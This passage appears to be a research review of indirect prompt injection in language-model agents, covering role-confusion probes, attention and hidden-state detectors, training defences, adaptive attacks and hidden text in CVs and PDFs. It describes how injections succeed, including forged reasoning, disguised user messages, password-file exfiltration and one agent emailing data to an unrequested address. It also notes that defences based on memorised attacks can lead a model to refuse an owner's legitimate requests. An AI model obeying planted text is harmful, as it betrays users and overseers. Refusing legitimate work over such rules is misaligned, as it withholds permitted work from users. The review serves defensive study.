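| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
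| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tags had some effect, since the tool scores had been 0 to 5.3 per cent in user tags. But text that sounded like a user still registered mainly as user text. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

Position can also outweigh tags. In another test on gpt-oss-20b, the researchers stripped the tags from conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted a correctly tagged system prompt 100 tokens in. The probe gave that prompt a system score of about 5 per cent, while untagged text at the start scored close to 100 per cent.

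These results are good evidence that wording and position move hidden states in the same direction as tags do. Ye and colleagues also claim that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model, but their probes can't establish this. A probe measures a hidden state only along the directions it learned from neutral web text, and the model could also record the real tag along another direction that wording does not affect. The researchers accepted a probe only if it worked on ordinary, correctly tagged conversations. Wording and tags agree in those conversations, so this check could have favoured probes that respond to wording. A stricter test would be to train a new probe on text whose wording and tags conflict, and see whether it could recover the tags.

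### Whether confusion makes attacks succeed

Ye and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded far more often when they contained text written to resemble the target model's own reasoning. To test whether the style was responsible, they had another language model rewrite the forged reasoning in normal prose while keeping the argument. The share of attacks that got the target to supply harmful information it would normally refuse to give fell from 61 to 10 per cent. It fell on all six models tested, which came from OpenAI's gpt-oss, o4 and GPT-5 families.

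Smaller edits had smaller effects. Changing only the clipped grammar typical of model reasoning reduced the success rate to 26 per cent, and replacing only the most characteristic pair of words reduced it to 42 per cent. The quality of the argument seems to have mattered little, because forged passages with absurd justifications succeeded about as often (60 per cent) as those with plausible ones (63 per cent).

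This experiment is the best causal evidence in the paper because it shows that changing a text's style affects the attack's success. It does not show that style works by changing the role the model assigns to the text, since a rewrite may also make a passage less familiar to the model or its false claims easier to recognise. A direct test would keep the text the same, shift the model's hidden states for that text along the probe's direction, and measure whether the model became more or less likely to comply. The paper reports no such test. The experiment also used messages typed by a user, so it tested direct attacks rather than indirect injection.

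For indirect injection, the evidence is correlational. The researchers asked an agent based on gpt-oss-20b to summarise a web page containing a planted command to send a file of passwords to an outside server. They wrote 212 templates to surround the command. Some presented the command as coming from the user, some presented it as coming from a tool, and the controls gave no source. The command stayed the same throughout, and the researchers measured the Userness of its tokens alone. Over 1,000 attempts, the share in which the agent sent the file rose from 2 per cent in the group with the lowest Userness to 70 per cent in the group with the highest.

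Templates that named the user as the source made up 24 per cent of the total but all of the top 5 per cent for Userness. Simply stating that the user wrote the command was therefore enough to move its hidden states towards those of real user text. The controls, one of which put the command in an off-screen block, clustered at the low end of the scale. Hiding a command from people does not seem to make a model more likely to process it as the user's.

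Ye and colleagues used a logistic regression to check whether the templates that named the user might have been better attacks for some other reason. Userness still predicted success after controlling for the claimed source, with a coefficient of 6.01. A rise of 10 percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.601), which would raise a 20 per cent chance of success to about 31 per cent.

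That makes the correlation harder to dismiss, but it could still have another cause. A template might independently make a command sound more official and raise its Userness, and the regression would not separate the two effects. The 1,000 attempts also reused the same templates, ten web pages and one command, so they varied much less than 1,000 unrelated attempts would.

They also used only one model, gpt-oss-20b, which was unusually vulnerable. In the researchers' other agent test, ordinary injections succeeded in 26 per cent of attempts on this model but in no more than 2 per cent on the others, which appear to have included gpt-oss-120b. Yet the two gpt-oss models had almost the same Userness (87.6 and 85.2 per cent) in the test with tool tags. So although role confusion may make an injection possible, something else must determine how often it works.

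### Recognising familiar attacks

Ye and colleagues think the other factor is memorisation. They argue that a model can resist a planted command in only two ways. It can process the command as tool output, whatever the wording, or it can match the command to attacks from its training. Only the first would work against attacks in an unfamiliar form. Their results fit memorisation, because models that resisted almost all ordinary injections sent the file in 56 to 70 per cent of attempts when the page also contained forged reasoning.

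Relying on memorised attacks can also lead a model to refuse legitimate requests. If it has learned to treat every request to upload a password file as an attack, it may refuse its owner, who might have a good reason to ask.

A third possible explanation is that the model compares a command with the task. It could reject an instruction to email configuration files simply because the instruction has nothing to do with a question about bin collections, even if it had never seen the attack before and did not track where the instruction came from. Saxton's home system, which reported the planted instructions on his fake council page and followed none of them, could have worked in any of these three ways, since a refusal looks the same from outside in each case.

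### Attention that moves to the planted text

*Attention Tracker* (2024) offers an account based on attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens into the processing of the current one. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head distributes a total weight of one over the tokens so far. The paper describes a "distraction effect", in which some heads give less weight to the original instruction when the data contains an injection. For a single head, let A(I) be its total weight on the instruction and A(D) its total weight on the data. The method's published code computes a focus score:

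FS = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

If an attention head gives the resident's question a weight of 0.3 and the council's page 0.2, its focus score is 0.6. If a planted command changes those weights to 0.1 and 0.4, the score falls to 0.2. The method selects heads whose scores clearly separate normal inputs from attacks in a small training set. It then averages those heads' scores on each new input and flags the input if the average is low.

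Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested whether attention-based detection works for agents. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input, so guessing scores 0.5. The method averaged 0.97 across five models on short, single-message attacks. It averaged 0.57 on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks in which some tool results contain planted instructions.

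One reason may be that an attack does not always draw attention away from the user's instruction. In Qwen2-1.5B, the model that Kawasaki and Lee examined most closely, 41.7 per cent of the heads gave more weight to the instruction when an AgentDojo attack was present. The original method ignores these because it keeps only heads whose attention to the instruction falls. A classifier that used every head reached an average of 0.94 on AgentDojo, but only after training on AgentDojo examples. The test used only 51 AgentDojo samples and small models from 2024 or earlier, and HiddenLayer, an AI security company, sponsored the work.

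Distraction therefore describes some attacks on short prompts, but it probably isn't a general account of injection. It also doesn't explain why a model obeys a planted command, because the model has to attend to the command whether it obeys it, summarises the page or warns the user.

### Hidden states that reveal an injection

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, found a strong sign of planted instructions in models' hidden states. This suggests that role confusion is incomplete, since complete confusion should leave little sign that a command came from the wrong place. They ran eight open models on AgentDojo, from Qwen3.5-2B with 2 billion parameters to Kimi-K3 with 2.8 trillion. Each time a model was about to write, they recorded its hidden state and whether the latest tool result contained a planted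 instruction. They call the presence of such an instruction exposure, whether or not the attack succeeds.

Simple probes trained on these hidden states detected exposure with AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979, even though the kind of task, the system prompt and the wording of the attack were all new to the probes. The researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same test data, which inflates the results slightly. The signal was also present in two Qwen models before instruction tuning (0.964 and 0.945), so later training did not create it.

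When Kawasaki and Lee trained classifiers on hidden states from one dataset and tested them on others, the average AUROC was only 0.58, whereas Dong and colleagues' probe for Qwen3-8B, trained on AgentDojo, reached 0.965 on two other agent benchmarks. Dong and colleagues had tens of thousands of training examples, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because their probe reached 0.909 with only 256 examples, and one of Kawasaki and Lee's datasets had 546. Kawasaki and Lee also used only the last layer, older models, and a mixture of chat messages and agent tasks. A probe may transfer well between agent benchmarks but poorly from chat to agent tasks.

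The exposure signal and role confusion can exist in the same model, as they do in gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues measured which role a command's tokens resemble, while Dong and colleagues measured, at the point where the model starts to write, whether the latest tool result contained a command. A hidden state could reflect both that a command resembles a user's and that it came from a tool.

To find out what their probes detected, Dong and colleagues gave each model 128 candidate descriptions and compared its responses with the probe's scores. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. The broader description, that there was a risk of prompt injection, was not the best match for any model. The probes may therefore detect instructions in unusual places rather than attacks specifically.

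### Registering an injection and following it

A probe can find information in a model's hidden states that the model never uses. If a signal in those states marked an injection and controlled the model's actions, attacks should succeed less often against models with a clearer signal. Dong and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent carried out the planted task, and their figures show no such pattern.

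| Model | AUROC for exposure | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.979 | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.977 | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.976 | 24.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.951 | 2.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.949 | 0.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.936 | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.934 | 13.0% |

The paper gives two AUROCs for Kimi-K3, 0.977 and 0.960, and an attack success rate of 1.5 per cent. The smallest model completed only 55 per cent of its users' tasks, so its low attack success rate may be partly because it could not complete some of the attackers' tasks either.

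Much of the signal may come from the text itself. When Dong and colleagues ran transcripts from the other models through Qwen3-8B, a probe on Qwen3-8B detected exposure about as well as each model's own probe. A company whose agent uses a closed model could therefore monitor its transcripts with a small open model. But the result weakens the idea that the agent has secret knowledge of the attack, because a planted command changes the hidden states of any capable model that reads it, including one with no decision to make.

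The model's written reasoning gives more direct evidence of a gap between recognising a risk and acting on it. The researchers examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just received an injection and the probe had detected it. GPT-5.4 classified the model's reasoning and next action in each turn. In 47.0 per cent of the turns, the model recognised the risk in its reasoning but did not respond safely. In 30.9 per cent it did not consider the risk, and in 22.1 per cent it recognised the risk and acted safely. These turns came from the attacks that worked best, so the shares don't describe typical use. They do show that role confusion can't be the whole explanation, because in nearly half the turns the model failed to respond safely despite recognising the risk.

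Dong and colleagues then tried using the probe's signal to change what the model did. Whenever the probe detected exposure, they started the model's reasoning with a short reminder that the tool content was untrusted and that the model should return to the user's task. On a set of difficult attacks, Qwen3-8B's attack success rate fell from 47.2 to 2.9 per cent. It also fell to 3.6 per cent when they ignored the probe and added the reminder at every turn, so the reminder accounted for nearly all of the reduction. The probe limited the damage to ordinary tasks, of which the model completed 69.1 per cent with the probe and 54.3 per cent without it.

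A model can follow an injected instruction even after an explicit warning. Across 4,260 runs with the defence at various settings, the attack succeeded in 108 even though the probe had fired and the warning was in place. In one of these, the user had asked for the best-rated French restaurant in Paris that opened on Sundays. The model's reasoning began with the warning, restated the user's question correctly and chose a restaurant. The model then emailed its answer to an address the user had never mentioned. A check outside the model could have blocked that email, because the user had not asked for one.

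## Training and building models to separate instructions from data

Dong and colleagues put a reminder before a model's reasoning without changing the model, and some attacks still succeeded. Other defences try to separate instructions from data more firmly by changing how the fetched page appears in the model's input, or by changing the model.

### Marking the untrusted text

Spotlighting, an early method from Microsoft, changes only the prompt. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the untrusted document. Datamarking puts a symbol between all its words, so the council's page might begin "Garden^waste^collection". Encoding rewrites the whole document in a code such as base64, which looks like random letters and digits but which a capable model can read.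 In each version, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

The researchers wrote 1,000 documents that each told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword, and counted an attack as successful if the model did so. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, at least half of the attacks worked. Delimiters roughly halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1 per cent and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, the rate was 8.0 per cent with datamarking and 1.8 per cent with encoding. Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four ordinary language tests. Encoding lowered them sharply, although GPT-4 could still work with encoded text.

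An attacker who learns which delimiter a system uses can write the closing symbol into the page, and Hines and colleagues advised against delimiting. They believed that the other versions worked by giving the model a continuous signal of where the text came from. Google's tests for *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggest a different explanation. Researchers inserted a marker after every eight characters of incoming emails and found that this worked mainly by breaking the attack's key words into unfamiliar tokens, which made the model less likely to react to them. If so, the defence worked because the model had trouble recognising the command, not because it had learned to distrust the email.

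### Training on conflicts between sources

Spotlighting depends on the model giving the system prompt more weight than the page. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) proposed training models to do this. They compared a language model to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full access to the machine. Operating systems solved that problem with levels of privilege, and the researchers wanted models to follow the more privileged source whenever two instructions conflict. They generated artificial conflicts across three levels and trained GPT-3.5 on them, first with examples of good responses and then with reinforcement learning. In one such example, a council page might order the assistant to report a price of zero, and the good response would be "£52".

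StruQ and SecAlign, two defences from 2024, use reserved tokens to mark a single boundary between instructions and data. Both use a filter to delete those tokens from the data, so that a page cannot contain a boundary of its own. StruQ then trains the model on examples in which the correct response ignores planted instructions.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, used pairs of responses instead. One response in each pair follows the trusted instruction and the other follows the planted one. Let x be the prompt, y⁺ the answer "£52" and y⁻ the answer "free". Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of it from before training. The method, direct preference optimisation, minimises

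L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. At the start the two models agree, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of "£52" and halves that of "free", then with β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22. The model therefore learns to avoid the wrong answer as well as to produce the right one.

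According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), both defences cut the success of hand-written attacks to almost zero, and SecAlign did the same for attacks generated by an optimisation program. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded 2 per cent of the time against a later version, Meta SecAlign. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the hierarchy to five levels and makes the loss larger for more serious violations, such as a tool result that overrides a platform's safety rule.

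### A separate embedding for data

These methods all leave a word with the same embedding wherever it comes from. ASIDE, the design by Zverev and colleagues, gives each word one embedding for instructions and another for data. The program around the model labels each token as instruction or data, and the model rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees, taking the numbers in pairs and turning (x₁, x₂) into (−x₂, x₁). If the embedding of "tell" began with (0.3, −0.8) in the resident's question, it would begin with (0.8, 0.3) in the council's page. The rotation is fixed, so the model has no extra parameters to learn. An attacker cannot remove it, because the program assigns the labels by source, regardless of what the text says.

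The main alternative, segment embeddings, adds a learned list of numbers to the embedding of each data token. The researchers compared both designs with a standard model whose input had special tokens around the data and a prompt explaining them. They trained six open models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on about 52,000 ordinary requests and responses that included no attacks.

ASIDE raised the SEP score, which measures how well a model ignores a short extra task when it arrives as data, by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over the standard design. Segment embeddings brought no consistent gain. Usefulness here is the share of those extra tasks that the model carries out when they arrive as instructions. On four of the six models, ASIDE did not reduce it:

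| Model | SEP, standard | SEP, segment embeddings | SEP, ASIDE | Usefulness, standard | Usefulness, ASIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

Usefulness did fall on the other two models, from 70.3 to 63.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0 to 25.3 per cent for Mistral 7B. Mistral was also the model with the gain of 44.1 points, but its SEP score is based on only about a quarter of the cases, because the score excludes tasks that a model fails even when they are given as instructions. Zverev and colleagues attribute Mistral's loss of usefulness to a brittle measure, because its score rose slightly on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges the quality of answers. Segment embeddings had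 the highest AlpacaEval score on all six models, so ASIDE's better separation may come with slightly worse answers.

ASIDE also made planted instructions less effective. In one benchmark, an attack succeeded if the model printed the word "hacked". When the instruction came after the data, the average success rate fell from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent. When copies came both before and after the data, it fell from 45 to 36 per cent. The effect varied widely between models. In the first test, the rate fell from 47.0 to 8.1 per cent for Qwen3 8B, but only from 44.3 to 43.7 per cent for Llama 2 7B.

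To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers took a finished ASIDE model and gave the planted tokens instruction embeddings. The model then carried out the planted task almost twice as often. This is direct causal evidence, which the work on role confusion lacked for indirect injection. With both ASIDE and segment embeddings, a simple classifier could separate instruction tokens from data tokens perfectly at the first layer. The difference largely persisted through the later layers with ASIDE, but shrank to about the level of a standard model with segment embeddings.

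The tests covered only single exchanges with small models and used a fixed set of attacks. ASIDE also requires software to identify in advance which text is data. An email program can do this for incoming mail, but a chatbot does not receive pasted text separately from the rest of a user's message.

### Text that poses as the user

Most deployed models have no such labels on their tokens and depend on role tags. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) studies role spoofing, which exploits this dependence. The attacker gains control of a model by impersonating the user, for instance with text in a web page that imitates the style of a user's message, the markers around it, or both. However well a model has learned the instruction hierarchy, which ranks users above web pages, it will obey text that it mistakes for the user's.

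The imitation should be easy to detect because only the surrounding software can insert the special tokens that separate messages. An imitation in a web page becomes ordinary text tokens. The researchers proved that a network with only two layers could identify the sender of any passage by looking back to the last genuine special token. Yet all the commercial models they tested were vulnerable. The table shows how often each model carried out a set of malicious AgentDojo tasks when the real user requested them and when the request was in a tool result, disguised as the user's.

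| Model | Disguised result as a share of real user | Disguised tool result | Real user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 103.6% | 29.7% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.3% | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.6% | 61.7% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.9% | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.1% | 22.0% | 34.8% |

The ratio in the first column of figures matters most, because a model may refuse a harmful task whoever asks for it. (Opus 5's ratio exceeds 100 per cent by less than the margin of error.) In simpler tests with mostly everyday tasks, the disguised request succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on five models and 72.5 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

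These tests favoured the attacker, who could insert text into a tool result without the program reformatting it. Under AgentDojo's usual formatting, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4 but not on Opus 5. With JSON, another common format, and text adapted to it, the ratio for Opus 5 was 83.6 per cent. The choice of format therefore offers little protection against an attacker who knows which one the program uses. Hiding the text probably helps this attacker more than most, because a forged user message would look strange to anyone who saw it on the page.

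Training a model to see through one kind of disguise did little to help it see through the other. Qwen3.5-27B at first misjudged the sender in every test, whether the disguise was misleading wording or forged markers. After training on misleading wording, it passed all the new tests of that kind but still failed every test with forged markers in Qwen's own format, and passed only 36.2 per cent of those with markers in other formats. After training on forged markers, it recognised all of them but still failed every wording test. The researchers explain that trusting any marker and trusting only genuine ones lead to identical answers on ordinary conversations, so training on those conversations cannot teach a model which rule to use.

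Their remedy compares the role the model appears to assign to each token with the token's actual source. They trained role probes, the classifiers that estimate a token's role from hidden states, on fake conversations filled with random tokens. The software can always identify which text came from a tool, so it can raise an alarm if the probe gives any token in a tool result a high enough score for another role. On Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, this caught more than 99 per cent of the injections that had succeeded at least once in eight runs, with no false alarms. It outperformed both classifiers trained on real injections and probes built on the method of Ye and colleagues, which used single messages.

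Asking the model who had sent a passage was also accurate until the attacker added a line telling the model how to answer. Gemma then identified none of the injections and Qwen identified 25 per cent, while the probes still detected them all. The probes raised no false alarms on 2,156 clean runs and conversations. If these were a random sample of ordinary use, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.14 per cent. The probes need access to the model's hidden states, and they miss injections that do not impersonate anyone. The researchers report no attack tuned against the probes.

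### Attackers who adapt

That last gap is the main objection to research on these defences in general. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks indicates very little, because a real attacker will look for attacks that are not on the list. The 14 researchers, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks. They used automated attacks that adjusted to each defence, and an online competition with more than 500 participants. They checked every successful attack by hand.

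| Defence | What it changes | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | the prompt | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeating the user's request after the data) | the prompt | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| StruQ | the model's training | near 0% | 100% |
| Meta SecAlign | the model's training | 2% | 96% |

An attack on StruQ counted as successful if it made the model produce a fixed phrase, and an attack on the other three if it made an agent carry out the attacker's task in AgentDojo. Separate filters did no better. Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three of them, including Meta's PromptGuard, and 71 per cent of the time against a fourth. The automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of a selected group of scenarios, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

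The rates don't predict what a stranger could do with a hidden sentence on a council page, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, for the filters, access to the filter's confidence scores. The human result shows that somebody in a large group eventually beat each defence, which doesn't mean that a typical attempt worked. Their description of spotlighting also matches delimiting, the version that its inventors had advised against, so datamarking and encoding may have worked better. These points weaken the numbers more than the conclusion, since an attacker who cannot see the resident's answer can still practise on their own account with the same assistant.

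Defenders can reply that a partial defence is still worth having, and Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters, which stop unsophisticated attacks. The larger developers have also begun to test against attackers who adapt. Anthropic (2025), in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, describes an internal attack program that tries and combines many techniques already known to work. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* gives a success rate of 1 per cent for such an attacker, and describes this as a meaningful risk and the problem as unsolved. A program that combines known techniques is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks, but an easier one than an attacker who invents new techniques.

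### What developers reported in 2026

Developers release each major model with a system card, a document that includes safety test results. Anthropic's cards contain the most detailed figures on prompt injection. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in a later article, Opus 4.8. The figures for Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* and Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

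| Model and date of card | Setting | Attempts | Extra safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February | coding | 200 | off | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, February | graphical interface | 1 | off | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, February | graphical interface | 200 | off | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, February | graphical interface | 200 | on | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, May | browser | 1 | off | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8, May | browser | 1 | on | 0.5% |
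| Opus 5, July | browser | not given | not given | 0% |
| Opus 5, July | general test by Gray Swan, a security firm | 15 | not given | 2.0% |

How well a model resists injection depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding environment but eventually gave way to most attacks when it operated a graphical interface. In a browser, Opus 4.8 resisted just over two thirds of attempts on its own, and the safeguards around it stopped nearly all the rest.

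The zero success rate for attacks on Opus 5 comes from 129 scenarios. Opus 4.8 had already scored zero across 129 browser environments with safeguards on and its reasoning mode off, so the test may now be too easy to show further progress. If each scenario counts as one trial, 129 failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3 per cent on attacks of the same kind. More trials would narrow that range but would not cover new kinds of attack. In a June 2026 post, the programmer Simon Willison discussed a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed. He thinks the developers' training has made attacks much harder, but he still would not deploy a system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage.

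On Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8, 16.5 per cent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from Anthropic's own system card. The results in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 are hard to compare with them, because OpenAI tested only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and reported a robustness score instead of a success rate.

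Opus 5 also obeyed disguised tool results about as often as real users in the role-spoofing tests. This is compatible with the 2 per cent rate, because Edelman and colleagues designed their attack around one weakness and gave the attacker control of the raw text. But it does show that the 2 per cent rate applies to a particular set of attacks. Schneier similarly says that developers are getting much better at blocking injection in specific cases, although preventing it in general is impossible.

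### How a small rate grows

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A rate of 1 per cent then grows as follows:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 200 | 86.6% |
| 459 | 99% |

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7 per cent for one attempt, 33.6 per cent for ten and 63 per cent for 100 on Gray Swan's test. From a single-attempt rate of 4.7 per cent, the formula gives 38 per cent for ten attempts and 99 per cent for 100.

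This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success in a tenth of scenarios and no chance in the rest, for an average of 1 per cent. After 100 attempts, the attacker will have succeeded in almost all the vulnerable scenarios, which is about 10 per cent of the total instead of the 63 per cent given by the formula. The formula overstates the risk when vulnerability varies and the attacker merely repeats the attempt, but it can understate the risk when the attacker learns from each failure.

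Someone who plants text on a public page can reach many people's assistants, so they do not have to attack the same person repeatedly. If 5,000 residents' assistants read the council's page in a month and each has a 1 per cent chance of obeying the hidden instruction, the expected number that obey is 50, whether or not the outcomes are independent.

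## Hidden content that steers without giving an order

The council's original hidden sentence, "There is no charge for this service", gives no order, so a model could repeat it even if it ignored every command in a page it fetched. Invented facts and extra tasks hidden in a file can steer a model in the same way.

### Hidden qualifications in CVs

According to Murray, news reports of job applicants hiding white text in their CVs to influence language models date from 2023. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 real CVs held by hireEZ, a recruitment company, and flagged hidden text in 2,030 of them, or about 1 per cent. In more than 90 per cent of these, the hidden text listed skills, jobs or other material a recruiter might look for, and contained no instruction. Murray had found mostly commands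 to recommend the candidate, but he had searched for known phrases of that kind.

The estimate of 1 per cent is rough. Manual checks suggest that about one flag in seven was wrong. The researchers also checked 100 CVs that two detectors had cleared and found nothing hidden, but up to 3 per cent of all the cleared CVs could still contain hidden content. The true share could therefore be slightly below 1 per cent or as high as about 4 per cent.

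Some of this text was never meant for a language model. In the older of the two collections, the flagged share was already 0.6 to 0.8 per cent between 2019 and 2023, when applicants were mainly trying to get past keyword searches. It rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 per cent by late 2025.

Hidden qualifications would mislead even a perfectly rational reader who could not tell that they were hidden. Suppose the visible part of a CV suggests a one in five chance that the candidate is suitable, which is odds of 1 to 4. If suitable candidates are six times as likely as others to have held a certain job, finding that job in the extracted text changes the odds to

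(1/4) × 6 = 3/2

or a 60 per cent chance. The reasoning is correct, but the job is invented.

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, compared hidden information with hidden commands. They took 150 pairs of LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements and had models rate each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They added hidden text containing keywords from the advertisement, an invented job or a command to rate the candidate highly. They counted an attack as successful if the rating rose by at least one level.

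| Model | Keywords | Invented experience | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.3% | 19.2% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.6% | 40.0% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 14.3% | 32.8% | 23.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.5% | 28.9% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning | 9.1% | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, minimal reasoning | 93.7% | 97.1% | 92.3% |

Invented experience worked better than a command in 10 of the 12 model configurations tested, and keywords were usually the weakest. In the last row, though, the content of the hidden text made almost no difference, so nearly any addition may have raised that model's ratings. The invented experience also came with a claim that the candidate met every requirement, which is more a judgment than a fact.

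A fourth attack added false statements that the employer had relaxed the job's requirements. It was the most effective attack on most models, reaching 97.5 per cent on GPT-4o mini. However, its text also included instructions on how to classify applicants, so the false statements may not account for the whole effect.

A higher rating helps a candidate only if it moves them past someone else. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) found that added text distorted rankings most when the candidates were similar in quality and few of them used it. Weaker candidates still sometimes overtook stronger ones near the cut-off.

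### Assignments altered to produce wrong answers

Teachers can use the same weakness against students who hand their assignments to a chatbot. Jin, Sung and colleagues (*TRAPDOC*, 2025) designed TrapDoc, which inserts zero-size text between visible words, for this purpose. They wanted the chatbot's answer to look plausible to a careless student but contain errors that a careful reader would recognise.

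Their program uses a language model to write a false version of the assignment. It then cuts the visible text into short segments and inserts pieces of the false version between them, so that the extracted text mixes the two.

The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on programming problems in PDFs, and measured how often the first program each model wrote passed the problem's tests. They also tried other kinds of hidden text:

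| Hidden text | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 80.2% |
| False version of the problem | 6.9% | 3.2% |
| A different problem | 0% | 0% |
| Copy of the problem with meaningless tags added | 29.1% | 60.9% |
| Instruction saying that the visible text is wrong | 66.9% | 13.2% |
| Negated copy, telling the model not to write the program | 74.6% | 72.5% |

Both models mostly ignored the order not to write the program, and the false version did far more damage. The instruction in the fifth row seems to have worked on o4-mini for an unintended reason, since the model often replied that it could not open the PDF. Some of the damage from the false version probably came from garbled text, because even the copy with meaningless tags lowered both scores.

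Jin and colleagues also tested summaries of 300 news articles and reviews of 100 research papers. Hidden false text made the output less accurate in both tasks. In a small blind test based on one paper, human evaluators noticed that the affected reviews mentioned technical terms and measurements that were not in the paper.

The method has limits as a way to catch cheating. In the researchers' preliminary test, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok did not read the invisible text, so a student could evade it by switching to one of those. A blind student who has not cheated could also receive the garbled version through a screen reader that uses the PDF's text.

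### A sixth problem

Hidden content can also add to the work a model does. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) made two algebra quizzes that looked the same on the page, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The text layer of the second PDF also contained a sixth problem, which was to solve t² − 11t + 24 = 0. He gave each file to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet.

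Both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge in the ordinary quiz. With the altered quiz, they also solved the sixth problem, correctly giving 3 and 8. Claude explained that this problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and that it had answered the problem for completeness. Codex also noted that the problem was not part of the visible quiz, and wrote in its answer sheet that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content rather than instructions.

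The altered file contained other hidden requests, including requests for the model's name and version and for a cryptographic signature. Neither assistant visibly complied with them. Howard had also swapped two questions in the text layer, but both assistants answered them in the printed order.

Howard ran each model only once on each file, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this happens. But the hidden text must have been the cause, because neither assistant could have produced the answer to that equation by chance.

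The hidden problem's "Solve" is technically an order, but the five visible problems are worded as orders too. The user had asked for answers to the quiz, so the assistants had a legitimate reason to solve the problems in it. A rule against following embedded instructions would either block all six problems or allow the hidden one. To exclude only the hidden problem, an assistant has to decide that "the quiz" means the printed page.

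### Regular structure taken as a request

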